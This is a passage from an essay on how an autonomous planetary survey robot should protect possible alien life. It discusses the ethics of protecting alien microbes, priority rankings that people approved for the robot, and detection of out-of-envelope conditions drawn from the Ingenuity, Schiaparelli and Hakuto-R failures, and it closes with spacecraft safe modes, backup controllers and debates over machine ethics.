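How much the robot should sacrifice to protect the brine depends partly on why microbes would matter. In *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life*, Persson (2012) finds that the main theories of moral standing (whether something counts morally for its own sake) range from giving all alien life strong protection to giving it none.

Some philosophers and scientists hold that alien microbes have value in themselves. In *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes, Plus a Thought about Artificial Life*, Schwitzgebel (2022) considers a universe in which Europa has microbes better in itself than one in which Europa is lifeless, so destroying the microbes would make the universe worse. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell also defends this view in *The Ethical Status of Microbial Life on Earth and Elsewhere* (2016), and extends it to individual microbes.

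The strongest objection is that almost nobody treats microbes on Earth this way. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that virtually no one feels guilty about taking an antibiotic. One reply is that the value belongs to communities of microbes. An abstract quoted in Daily Nous' *The Prime Directive & Microbes* concedes that protecting individual microbes may be absurd but argues for protecting their ecosystems. An antibiotic kills many bacteria without threatening microbial life on Earth, whereas contamination could wipe out the only life on another world. This reply is persuasive, but accepting it means giving up Cockell's claim about individuals. It also does not answer the question Peters (2018) raises in *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?* about how to ground a moral norm that applies to everyone. Someone who does not share Schwitzgebel's intuition about the two universes still has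 little reason to adopt it.

COSPAR's policy needs only the weaker view that alien life matters because of its value to science and people. But this value could run out. Once scientists had studied the microbes thoroughly and stored samples, nothing in the scientific argument would forbid destroying them. Defenders can reply that people value living things for more than information. For example, they still value a forest after botanists have catalogued it. Future scientists will also have questions that nobody can ask today. These replies make the view more protective, although the microbes' protection would still depend on people continuing to care about them.

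Others believe that only sentient beings, those capable of experiences such as pain or pleasure, have moral standing. The philosopher Peter Singer has long defended this boundary in arguments about animals. Van Belle (2026), reviewing the literature on alien life in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, describes it as the majority view. It is attractive because a microbe that feels nothing cannot be better or worse off from its own point of view. Critics answer that, on this view, sterilising an entire world of non-sentient life would wrong none of its inhabitants, which many people find hard to accept. Defenders can reply that it would wrong everyone who would have wanted that world to survive. For microbes, their position then leads to much the same advice as the view based on value to people.

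People can take a precautionary approach without first settling the argument. In 2010, 26 experts at a COSPAR workshop in Princeton endorsed investigating further before any interference likely to harm other worlds or life on them. Taken literally, precaution could prevent the exploration needed to find out whether a world has life, since every lander carries some microbes. Its defenders can answer by limiting it to irreversible harm and setting a probability low enough to accept, much as COSPAR does.

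All four positions support having the survey robot keep Earth's microbes out of the brine, at least until people know what the brine contains. They differ more on sampling, which could kill organisms, and on how much to spend protecting life that scientists have finished studying. A mapping robot does not have to decide either question, so its designers can agree on an instruction even if they hold different moral theories.

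### Turning values into instructions

Designers can write values into a robot's software as absolute prohibitions, ranked priorities or weights. COSPAR's policy absolutely prohibits a spacecraft carrying restricted samples from crashing on Earth. It also ranks protecting Earth above every other aim of planetary protection in Mars exploration. Each method can go wrong when values conflict.

Prohibitions are easy to test and hard to argue around, but they can leave a robot with no permitted option. If designers forbid any risk of contamination, the survey robot breaks the rule whether it stays, reverses or drives on. They could instead forbid particular actions, such as deliberately drilling into the brine. The robot can always obey such a rule by doing nothing, but then it would sink.

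With a strict ranking, the robot always has a best option, but a tiny gain in a higher value outweighs any loss in a lower one. A robot that ranks contamination above its own survival would destroy itself to reduce the probability of contamination from 2 in a billion to 1 in a billion. Ignoring small differences seems an obvious remedy, but it can make the robot's choices circular. Take three invented routes:

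| Route | Chance of contamination | Chance that the robot survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| B | 2 in 10,000 | 80% |
| C | 3 in 10,000 | 90% |

Suppose the robot ignores any difference in contamination smaller than 1.5 in 10,000 and then compares survival. It prefers B to A and C to B. But A and C differ by 2 in 10,000, which is too much to ignore, so it prefers A to C, and there is no route it doesn't reject for another. A fixed limit on contamination avoids this problem. The robot picks the route with the best chance of survival from those below the limit. If no route is below the limit, it picks the one with the least contamination.

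Weights let the robot balance a small risk to one thing against a large risk to another, but they also let it put anything at risk for a large enough benefit. If designers count contamination as a thousand times worse than losing the robot, it will accept almost a 1 in 1,000 chance of contamination to avoid its own certain destruction. That is nearly ten times COSPAR's limit for icy worlds. The designers may never have intended that trade, and nobody knows how to measure the weight it depends on.

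A ranking with fixed limits is the best starting point for the survey robot. Designers can add a few prohibitions on deliberate actions and use weights to choose among the less important goods, where a poor estimate does less damage.

### The survey robot's protected goods

In the survey robot case, the robot protects the following goods, with the most important first:

1. People, including later crews.
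2. Possible native life and any place where it could live.
3. Scientific evidence that contamination would spoil.
4. Equipment and landing sites belonging to others.
5. The robot and the data it has not yet sent.
6. The rest of the survey.

Life and evidence come before equipment because states can replace or pay for equipment, but nobody can restore a contaminated world. Other people's equipment comes before the robot because a space agency may risk its own property but not theirs. With no crew or foreign equipment nearby, the robot's first priority should be staying out of the brine, then saving itself, then finishing the survey.

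The space agency of the state that launched the robot approved this order before launch, after scientists, engineers and the agency's planetary protection officer had reviewed it. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise private missions, so a company could not have set the order on its own. COSPAR could advise on the order but not impose it. The ground team can apply the order but needs the agency's approval to change it, and the robot cannot change it.

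## Notice that conditions have left the design envelope

The survey robot has permission to act alone when an answer from Earth would come too late, and a ranked list of what to protect. Neither helps if its software treats the softening crust as ordinary ground. Software cannot search for a situation that nobody described to it, so it must rely on indirect signs, such as a reading outside the usual range or conflicting readings from two instruments. Several spacecraft have crashed even though their software had such signs.

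### Ingenuity's last flight

The small helicopter Ingenuity travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover as an experiment. Its engineers planned up to five flights in 30 days, but it flew 72 times in almost three years. They designed its navigation for flat, pebbly ground, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). Software worked out how the helicopter was moving by tracking rocks and other features between pictures from a black-and-white camera that pointed straight down.

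By December 2023 Ingenuity had reached a part of Jezero Crater with steep ripples of almost featureless sand. On flight 70, on 22 December, it crossed the widest stretch of such ground it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Travis Brown, the helicopter's chief engineer, said at a briefing in December 2024 that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on that flight, though no more than it had before, SpaceNews reported. On flight 71, the navigation trouble triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what it was designed for, and bounced. It did not appear to be damaged.

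The ground team planned flight 72 as a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and photograph the area. On 18 January 2024 Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began to descend 19 seconds after take-off. At about 20 seconds, the navigation software could no longer find enough features to follow. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. The team regained contact the next day, but pictures showing severe rotor damage did not arrive until six days after the flight.

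Engineers from JPL and AeroVironment, which helped design the helicopter, investigated the crash. In the scenario they consider most likely, the navigation errors left Ingenuity moving sideways at high speed when it hit the slope of a sand ripple. The impact made it pitch and roll, and its stiff rotor had to tilt with the body almost instantly. The rotor was spinning at nearly 640 kilometres an hour, according to CBS News' *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*, and the load from the tilt snapped all four blades about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and it drew so much power that the radio link failed.

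With only limited telemetry and photographs, and no flight recorder, the investigators could not work out the exact order of events around touchdown. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said several scenarios fitted the data. Fatigue, or unnoticed damage from flight 71, may have weakened the blades so much that they broke just before landing. It is also unclear how much the slope contributed, although Grip told CBS News it was probably the steepest Ingenuity had ever landed on. The team did abandon its early theory that the blades had struck the ground, because all four broke in about the same place.

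### What the helicopter would have had to measure

Ingenuity's software needed either a reliable measurement of sideways speed or a sign that its estimate had become unreliable. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how the software produced that estimate with a Kalman filter, which predicts a craft's state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter combined data from the camera, an inertial unit that measured acceleration and rotation, and an altimeter that measured the distance to the ground.

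Only the camera measured sideways motion directly. Without it, the software had to add up accelerations from the inertial unit, and small errors in that sum grow quickly. If the estimated orientation is wrong by one degree, the software treats a small part of Martian gravity as sideways acceleration. Over the 12 seconds between losing the features and landing, this alone would produce an error of almost 0.8 metres per second, compared with a design limit of about 0.5 for sideways speed at touchdown.

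The software that estimated speed from the camera images also assumed that the ground was flat. The camera measures angles, so the software has to multiply by the distance to the ground to get a speed. At a height of 12 metres, a feature directly below that shifts by 2.4 degrees a second corresponds to 0.5 metres per second. On a slope, some features are closer than others, so the same shift corresponds to different speeds. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) notes that the navigation method used on the Mars 2020 mission, which included Ingenuity, assumed flat terrain. It presents a method for a larger helicopter that could explore cliffs, craters and steep slopes.

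A Doppler radar would have given Ingenuity a second measurement of its speed that did not depend on visible features, but one is hard to fit on a helicopter that weighs less than two kilograms. The software could more easily have monitored how many features it was tracking. According to flight data, this number fell too low about 20 seconds into the flight, when the helicopter was already descending. A check during the hover, or a comparison with the two previous flights, might have given an earlier warning.

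The warning also has to lead to a safe response. On flight 71, the software reacted to the navigation trouble by starting an emergency landing, and the aircraft touched down at five times the design speed.

Roboticists already knew that bland ground was a problem. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes dunes in the region Opportunity explored where a rover could find almost no visual texture nearby. Ingenuity's navigation was more than good enough for the five flights its engineers planned. The helicopter left its design envelope because it kept flying after those five, and nobody could add a sensor after launch.

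### Two landers that misread their instruments

Ingenuity lacked a measurement it needed. Two landers had the measurements, but their software drew the wrong conclusions from them.

The European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the findings of the official inquiry. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its inertial unit could measure, and the unit correctly flagged that it had reached its maximum. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The team expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted about a second, according to a European Space Agency (ESA) statement quoted in Lakdawalla (2016). By the end, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander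 was almost upside down.

The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted this distance to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a true altitude of 3.7 kilometres would come out as roughly 3.6 kilometres below ground. A consistency check between the radar and the inertial unit failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it, and kept the wrong orientation. It released the parachute and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). Schiaparelli fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres an hour.

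The inquiry recommended simple checks that would have exposed the error. An altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The radar echoes also showed that the lander was not upside down, because its radar would then have pointed at the sky. The inquiry concluded that Schiaparelli might still have landed safely with the instruments it had. The swinging was predictable. When NASA simulated the descent with a better model of the parachute, the swinging exceeded the inertial unit's limit in a significant number of runs.

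The Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R lander on the Moon in April 2023 because of the opposite mistake. As the lander flew over the rim of a crater, the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. ispace (2023) found that the software classified this jump as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. The software estimated the lander's altitude as zero when it was still about 5 kilometres up, and the lander kept descending at about one metre per second. At that speed it would have needed another 83 minutes to reach the ground, but it ran out of fuel and fell.

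Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that engineers had included the rule to protect the lander against a failed sensor. The rule was reasonable for the original landing site, a plain with few craters. But ispace moved the site into Atlas Crater after the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not represent the terrain along the new route well enough. The jump could have been predicted from a map of the route. The lander could also have detected its mistake when its estimated altitude reached zero and it had not touched the ground.

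In both crashes, the software detected conflicting data but attributed the error to the wrong source, because its designers had decided in advance which instrument to distrust.

### Checking readings against limits

The simplest way to detect trouble is to set limits on individual readings. Engineers choose a range for each one, such as tilt or motor current, and the software raises an alarm when a reading leaves its range. Limits work best when they follow from physics, such as the rule that altitude above the ground can't be negative, because those limits still hold in situations nobody foresaw.

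A robot can also check its predictions against limits. *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (2025) tested a monitor on a simulated vehicle in a 100-metre-square area with several kinds of soil. The monitor estimated how far the wheels would sink and how much the slope endangered the vehicle, then stopped it before it reached ground that exceeded the limits. Across ten random terrains, the vehicle broke the limits twelve times without the monitor and never with it, provided the safety margin for uncertainty was large enough. The result is encouraging but depends on a standard formula for how wheels sink into soil. The crust under the survey robot weakens as the robot warms it, and a formula with fixed soil properties would not account for that change.

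If the survey robot's limit allowed 1 centimetre of sinkage, the robot would take half an hour to reach it. A limit on tilt might never trigger, because all the wheels could sink evenly. If the robot detected the sinking an hour later than in the case, it would have 9 hours to act instead of 10.

### Comparing predicted with measured motion

A robot can also predict the result of its own action and check whether it happened. For a rover, the usual measure is wheel slip. Promit, Chakma and colleagues (2026), in *Escape Without a Recipe*, calculate it for each wheel as

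slip = (rω − v) / max(|rω|, |v|, 0.05)

where r is the wheel's radius, ω is how fast it turns and v is its actual speed over the ground. The product rω is the speed at which the wheel would travel if it rolled without slipping. The 0.05 metres per second in the denominator keeps the result from jumping about when the rover is almost still. If the wheels turn at 0.10 metres per second and the rover moves at 0.02, the slip is 0.8. A slip of 1 means that the wheels are spinning on the spot.

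Slip can rise very quickly. In one loose-sand test in *Terrain-Adaptive Grouser Wheel for Optimal Planetary Exploration* (2026), it approached 1 after about 2.4 seconds. In *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025), a heavy vehicle's wheels reached the commanded speed on ice while the vehicle itself moved much more slowly, so a robot that only counted wheel turns would have missed the slip.

The robot therefore needs a separate measurement of its speed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that Mars rovers get this by tracking features in camera images, because wheel slip makes counting wheel turns unreliable. A smooth salt flat has few features to track, so a slip detector could fail there for the same reason Ingenuity's navigation did.

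Promit and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise from two seconds of motion data whether a simulated Mars rover was driving normally, sinking or stuck. On 13,679 test samples it scored 0.966 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each of the three states equal weight. But the test samples came from the same three soil materials as the training samples, so the score does not show how well the network would do on other soils. The simulator also supplied the rover's exact speed, which a real rover would have to estimate. They have not tested the method on hardware.

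Their experiments also show that low slip does not guarantee progress. Random wheel commands produced less slip than the trained escape program but never freed the rover in 32 attempts. When the survey robot is parked, both speeds are zero and so is the slip, even though the robot is sinking.

### Looking for disagreement between instruments and models

Disagreement between instruments can reveal an error that no single reading shows. The software uses the other instruments to predict what one should read, subtracts the actual reading and divides the difference by its normal spread. A large result means that an instrument has failed or that the world differs from the model behind the prediction. With only two sources, the software cannot determine which is wrong. A third source, such as a map or a law of physics, can show which one is wrong if it does not rely on the same assumptions.

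The survey robot could compare its map with the behaviour of its wheels. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that maps of terrain shape may not capture slip or soft soil. A flat salt crust, for example, looks safe on such a map. If the wheels are sinking into ground the map marks as safe, the software should treat this as a sign that the map may be unreliable, as well as a warning about the wheels.

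Learned models can also supply predictions, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether conditions are familiar. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) tested a learned simulation of several robots that also estimated its uncertainty. For a mobile robot, about half of the predictions were made in unfamiliar conditions, and the model was confident in all of them. Checking how accurately the model could reconstruct the incoming data, and using its uncertainty only as supporting evidence, worked better.

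### Novelty detection on images

A camera can show unusual ground before the robot drives onto it. Novelty detection flags images unlike those a system was designed for or trained on. In PatchCore, one such method, a neural network turns small patches of ordinary images into lists of numbers, and the software stores a representative selection. It then converts each new image the same way, measures how far its patches are from the nearest stored ones, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The method needs no examples of unusual images, which makes it attractive for a world that nobody has seen up close.

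*VAD4Space* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such methods on pictures Curiosity took on Mars. The methods were trained on 9,302 small image tiles of typical ground, then tested on 426 typical tiles and 430 novel ones showing things like meteorites, mineral veins and broken rock. PatchCore did best, with an AUROC of 0.81, which means it ranks a random novel tile as stranger than a random typical one 81% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best earlier method scored about 0.71. PatchCore needed only 17 megabytes of memory and 28 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop processor, although a rover's computer would probably be slower.

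The novel tiles also included holes that Curiosity had drilled itself, which are unusual but harmless. Familiar-looking ground, such as the salt crust, can be dangerous. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring for novelty from checking whether operating conditions meet the specification, and from looking inside a model for signs that it is about to make an error. The paper describes novelty as at best a rough proxy for error, because models sometimes cope with unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

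Large general-purpose vision models may reduce the need for training images from the right planet. *OWLS* (2026) applied one, without retraining, to real pictures from Perseverance and from India's Pragyan rover on the Moon. The model could separate ground from hazards, but made mistakes in extreme lighting. These results were judged only by eye, because there were too few labelled pictures to calculate a score.

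Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, trained software to recognise danger instead of novelty. They collected recordings of a wheeled robot driving off-road until a person took over to prevent an accident. Annotators marked the moment in each video when it became unsafe to continue. From 163 of these events, the software learned to estimate the chance that such a moment would come within the next four seconds. Kang and Seo tested it at five new sites, tuning every method to a target of ten false alarms an hour. It detected 85 of 142 hazards, or 60%. The best of nine other methods detected 26, or 18%.

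This is a large improvement on difficult terrain, but the software still missed 57 hazards. It also learned from hazards that people could see on video. People would probably take the salt crust for firm ground too, so a detector trained on their judgement might make the same mistake.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the survey robot makes 500 checks a day and conditions are outside the design envelope in one check out of 10,000. The detector catches 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal checks.

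With 500 checks a day, a true case occurs once every 20 days, and the robot detects one about every three weeks. But 2% of almost 500 normal checks gives about 10 false alarms a day. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0047

or roughly one in 210. If the robot stopped for an hour after every alarm, it would lose ten hours a day, almost always for nothing.

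Catching more of the true cases would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all of them, only about one alarm in 200 would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If they occurred in 0.02% of normal checks instead of 2%, about one alarm in three would be real.

The Curiosity pictures show the same effect. Genilotti and colleagues repeated their test with only 5% novel tiles, which is more realistic than half. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are real as the detector becomes more sensitive. Guessing would score about 0.50 when half the tiles are novel and 0.05 when 5% are. In a third test, they deliberately added some novel tiles to the training images, as might happen by accident if nobody checked them all. The table compares PatchCore with PaDiM, a method that describes normal images statistically.

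| Test on Curiosity images | PatchCore AUROC | PatchCore precision-recall | PaDiM AUROC | PaDiM precision-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half the tiles novel | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 5% novel | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 5% novel, with novel tiles in training | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

When novel tiles became rare, PatchCore's AUROC hardly changed but its precision-recall score fell from 0.75 to 0.16, a drop that a designer who looked only at the AUROC would miss. When the training images included novel tiles, PatchCore did worse than guessing, while PaDiM's performance fell only slightly. The best detector in a clean test may be the wrong choice for a mission that trains its detector on unchecked images it has collected.

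Waiting for three alarms in a row can remove many false ones. If errors are independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. At 500 checks a day, this happens about once in 250 days. The robot would still detect 86% of new conditions in their first three checks, if they last that long. If a new condition began every 20 days, the robot would get about eleven real alarms for each false one.

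The delay is acceptable for the survey robot. Checks spread evenly over a day are about three minutes apart, so the robot would sink only 2 millimetres between the first and the third. Ingenuity, with 12 seconds left, would have needed much more frequent checks.

Kang and Seo use a more flexible version of this idea, called CUSUM. The software keeps a running total C and updates it with every image:

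C(new) = max(0, C(old) + z − k)

Here z is how far the danger score lies above its normal level, in units of its usual spread, and k is 3. The software raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 5.5, three images in a row with a z of 5 trigger an alarm, because each adds 2 to the total. One image with a z of 8 adds 5, which is not enough, and the total falls again when the next images are normal. Kang and Seo set the threshold for each site from a short drive over safe ground, so the survey robot would need a stretch of ground known to be safe.

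These methods work much less well if errors are not independent, and errors from one sensor usually are not. Dust on a lens is still there in the next picture, a low sun casts the same strange shadows for hours, and a miscalibrated sensor is wrong every time. If the check after a false alarm has a 50% chance of raising another, the chance of three in a row is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%. At 500 checks a day, the robot would get three false alarms in a row 2.5 times a day instead of once in 250 days.

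Missed detections repeat in the same way. If a detector mistakes the salt crust for firm ground in one picture, it will probably do so in the next hundred. The 95% detection rate may also be much lower in conditions that nobody foresaw, because engineers can measure it only on examples they have thought of.

Designers can make errors more independent by combining instruments that work in different ways, but they also have to look for shared causes. A rangefinder under the survey robot's chassis could measure sinking even if the ground had no visible texture. But the robot's waste heat might also melt the crust below the chassis, and if the ground there dropped as far as the wheels did, the measured distance would stay the same. A camera watching a rock several metres away would avoid that error, although it would need enough light and a clean lens. If both instruments showed the robot sinking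 over several checks, the software would have good reason to trust the alarm and decide whether the robot could safely stay there.

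## Decide whether stopping and waiting is enough

Most spacecraft respond to trouble by stopping work and waiting for the ground team. For the survey robot, this would mean parking. Whether that is enough depends on what happens to the robot and the things it must protect while it waits.

### How safe mode works

Spacecraft handle trouble with fault protection, onboard software that detects faults and responds to them without waiting for Earth. Its most general response is safe mode, which keeps the spacecraft powered and warm while it waits for instructions. Paula Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes a procedure that usually goes like this:

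1. A monitoring program finds a measurement beyond its limit, often several times in a row, and triggers the response.
2. The software ends the current command sequence and switches off everything the spacecraft can do without.
3. It turns the spacecraft to an orientation that keeps its temperature safe.
4. It switches to an antenna with a wide beam, which needs less careful pointing, and signals Earth.
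5. The ground team works out what went wrong and sends commands that return the spacecraft to normal work.

If the spacecraft stops receiving commands, another program keeps trying to restore the link until a command arrives, in case the fault lies in the spacecraft's own radio or pointing.

NASA's guidance on software design collects rules from several of its centres. It defines a safe state as one in which the spacecraft has a stable temperature and orientation, generates at least as much power as it uses, can receive commands and needs no immediate help. Under JPL's rules, the spacecraft must be able to stay in this state until the ground team can respond, typically for 14 days, so that one missed contact is not an emergency. It must also be able to cope with another fault while it waits. If restarting a computer does not clear a problem, each new attempt relies on less stored information,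 until only a minimal, well-tested configuration is running.

NASA's *Fault Protection* describes entering a safe state as a general-purpose response. The software does not have to identify what went wrong, so the same procedure can deal with a failed sensor, a bad command or a problem nobody thought of, as long as the problem triggers a monitor and stopping does no harm. Diagnosis is much harder, because people may have to compare hundreds of measurements with old data and design documents. Morgan leaves this work to the ground team even when the spacecraft has dealt with the immediate danger.

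### Two cases in which waiting made sense

NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, explains that the main computer was compressing stored data while writing the flyby commands to permanent memory, and it could not do both at once. Monitoring software detected that the computer had stopped sending its regular "heartbeat" signal and gave control to the backup computer. The probe stopped its observations, went into a steady spin and signalled Earth. The cause was a timing flaw in the commands that people had sent, and NASA found no fault in the hardware or software.

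The New Horizons ground team lost contact at 1:54 p.m. US Eastern time and found the backup computer's signal at 3:11. By about 10:30 that night they had an approved recovery plan, and they sent the first commands at 3:40 the next morning. A signal took roughly 4 hours 25 minutes each way, so the commands reached the spacecraft about 22 and a half hours after the fault. That wait was longer than the survey robot's reply time, but New Horizons was coasting through space and its condition did not get worse.

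The team had time for four round-trip exchanges with the probe before the flyby sequence was due to start. They used three for the recovery and kept one in reserve. The sequence began on schedule on 7 July. Lakdawalla (2015) reports in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* that the probe missed 30 of 496 planned observations, none of which the mission needed for its main goals.

Waiting also gave people time to think when the Spirit rover got stuck on Mars. In spring 2009 its wheels broke through a crust into soft, sulphate-rich sand. The ground team stopped driving in early May and did not try to free the rover until mid-November. A hasty attempt could have dug Spirit in deeper, so they first practised escape manoeuvres with test rovers in a sandbox at JPL. Spirit could wait because the sand supported it while it was parked.

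Spirit could not wait forever, though. It lost the use of a second wheel during the escape attempts. Driving backwards in January 2010 brought some progress, but the team ran out of time as winter approached. Spirit could not tilt its solar panels towards the low Sun, and its last signal arrived in March. Starting earlier would have left more time for driving, although nobody can tell whether it would have freed the rover. Halting was still reasonable, because the preparations took about six months and the approaching winter did not end the escape attempts until early 2010.

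### When a spacecraft has to keep going

Some faults develop faster than a signal can reach Earth. Morgan gives the example of a valve on Cassini that fails to close after raising the pressure in the fuel tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived, so Cassini carried software to respond to the fault.

Other events cannot be paused. A lander has nowhere to stop on its way down, and a Mars landing takes about seven minutes, often less than a signal needs to reach Earth. A probe entering orbit around a planet has to slow down at the right moment or it will fly past. When the engine of Japan's Akatsuki probe cut out early at Venus in December 2010, the probe circled the Sun for five years before a second attempt succeeded.

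For such events, Morgan explains, engineers reverse the usual priorities and rank completing the event above the spacecraft's safety. If a serious fault interrupts routine commands, the spacecraft drops them and does not restart them by itself, but if a fault interrupts a critical sequence, it deals with the fault and then continues the sequence.

New Horizons used both approaches within days of each other. Its team estimated that recovering from an unfamiliar fault could take four days. Most essential observations began three days before closest approach, so the team started the flyby sequence seven days before it. For the critical period, the team gave the probe an "encounter mode", in which it would restart after a fault and return to its schedule instead of entering safe mode. A restart took about seven minutes, so the team planned every essential observation twice, far enough apart that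 one restart could not ruin both. In the last two days before the flyby, the probe sent home a selection of its best data in case it did not survive.

Carrying on was sensible because people had prepared every step. They built 20 versions of the main sequence and tested it on the probe itself in 2012 and 2013. They also wrote an alternative that would turn the antenna forwards as a shield against dust, and decided they did not need it only after a final search for hazards.

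The survey robot has no such preparation for its situation. Its machinery works, but the ground under it is failing. A rule to continue the survey through any fault could take it farther onto the crust.

### Putting a simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can also give a robot two controllers. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a capable program that is hard to verify, such as a learned driving system, normally controls the robot. A much simpler program, which engineers can verify thoroughly, serves as a backup. A monitor keeps checking whether the simpler program could still bring the robot to safety from its present state, and switches to the backup before that becomes impossible.

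The handover has to happen well before any harm would occur. Suppose the survey robot's simple program can back it out of the crust only while the wheels are less than 10 cm deep. If the wheels sink 2 cm an hour, the program would have to take over within 5 hours, even though the wheels would not reach the brine for 10 hours.

The backup itself can also fail. NASA lost its Lewis satellite in 1997 because of a flawed safe mode. Investigators found that the operators had made the flaw fatal by relying on this untested mode and not watching the satellite closely enough. A backup that is an exact copy may fail together with the original. After the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt all of its identical file systems at once, including files it might need to enter safe mode. According to NASA's guidance, some missions have carried a separate,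 minimal program that can run without a file system.

For most machines, the simple controller's job is to stop safely. The survey robot needs one that can also move it, because parking does not meet NASA's definition of a safe state. If parked, the robot would sink into the brine after 10 hours. To stay out for the typical 14 days, it could sink no faster than 0.6 millimetres an hour. The ground team's command would arrive after 18 h 40 min. The robot would have to sink at about half its actual speed to stay out of the brine until then, and it might still be too deep to drive out.

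Switching off equipment would hardly help, because with a generator like Dragonfly's, the robot's 70 watts of electricity would add little to about 2 kilowatts of waste heat. Even if the robot could get rid of all 70 watts and sank proportionally more slowly, it would gain only about 20 minutes.

Designers could instead give the robot a general rule to reverse along its own tracks if it is still sinking after it has stopped. They could write this rule without foreseeing a melting crust, because the trigger is only that parking has failed. But the robot's weight and heat may have weakened the crust behind it, so reversing could drop it into the brine sooner. Driving on could do the same. Every option now endangers something the robot is supposed to protect, and an action chosen in advance may be the wrong one.

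### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether a machine in this position needs to reason about ethics. Much of the debate uses distinctions drawn by the philosopher James Moor, and the table follows his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

| Kind of agent | Definition | Moor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them | A watch that helps its owner to be on time |
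| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It applies general ethical principles to different situations and can resolve conflicts between them | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

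New Horizons would probably count as an implicit ethical agent. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2023) describes its autonomy system as rule-based, and people had decided beforehand when it should protect itself and when it should carry on. A survey robot that always reversed when parking failed would be an implicit agent too. A robot that instead estimated how each option would affect the goods on its list, and chose by their ranking, would be an explicit agent with a very narrow range.

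Moor considers implicit agents too modest a goal, because robots will need more ethical ability as they become more autonomous. But Moor acknowledges that computers lack common sense and do poorly in open, unpredictable environments. He expects explicit agents to do well enough only in a limited set of situations. A planetary surface is open and unpredictable, although a survey robot faces far fewer kinds of moral question than a hospital robot does.

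### Is safe design enough?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that the way to stop machines from doing harm is to make them safe, and that moral reasoning adds nothing useful. Engineers already make some dangerous machines safe with features such as the guard over a lawnmower's blades, and people limit where they use others, such as chainsaws. Even a program whose next move nobody knows, such as Google's AlphaGo, can be harmless if its setting is restricted, in this case to a board game.

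Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish between working in a morally serious situation and having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but Corti only advises a human operator, who makes the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

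The advice to restrict the setting is good for the survey robot. If its designers had known about the crust, they could have avoided the problem by marking salt flats as keep-out zones. But the robot's job is to map ground that nobody has seen up close, so they cannot confine it to ground they know is safe. The comparison with Corti does not hold, because Corti relies on an operator who can decide during the call, while the survey robot's operators cannot give it an answer for 18 h 40 min.

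Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that nobody should send a robot to such a place. They would be right if the possible harm to native life were serious enough. Their argument helps a space agency decide whether to launch, but it gives much less guidance to a robot that is already sinking.

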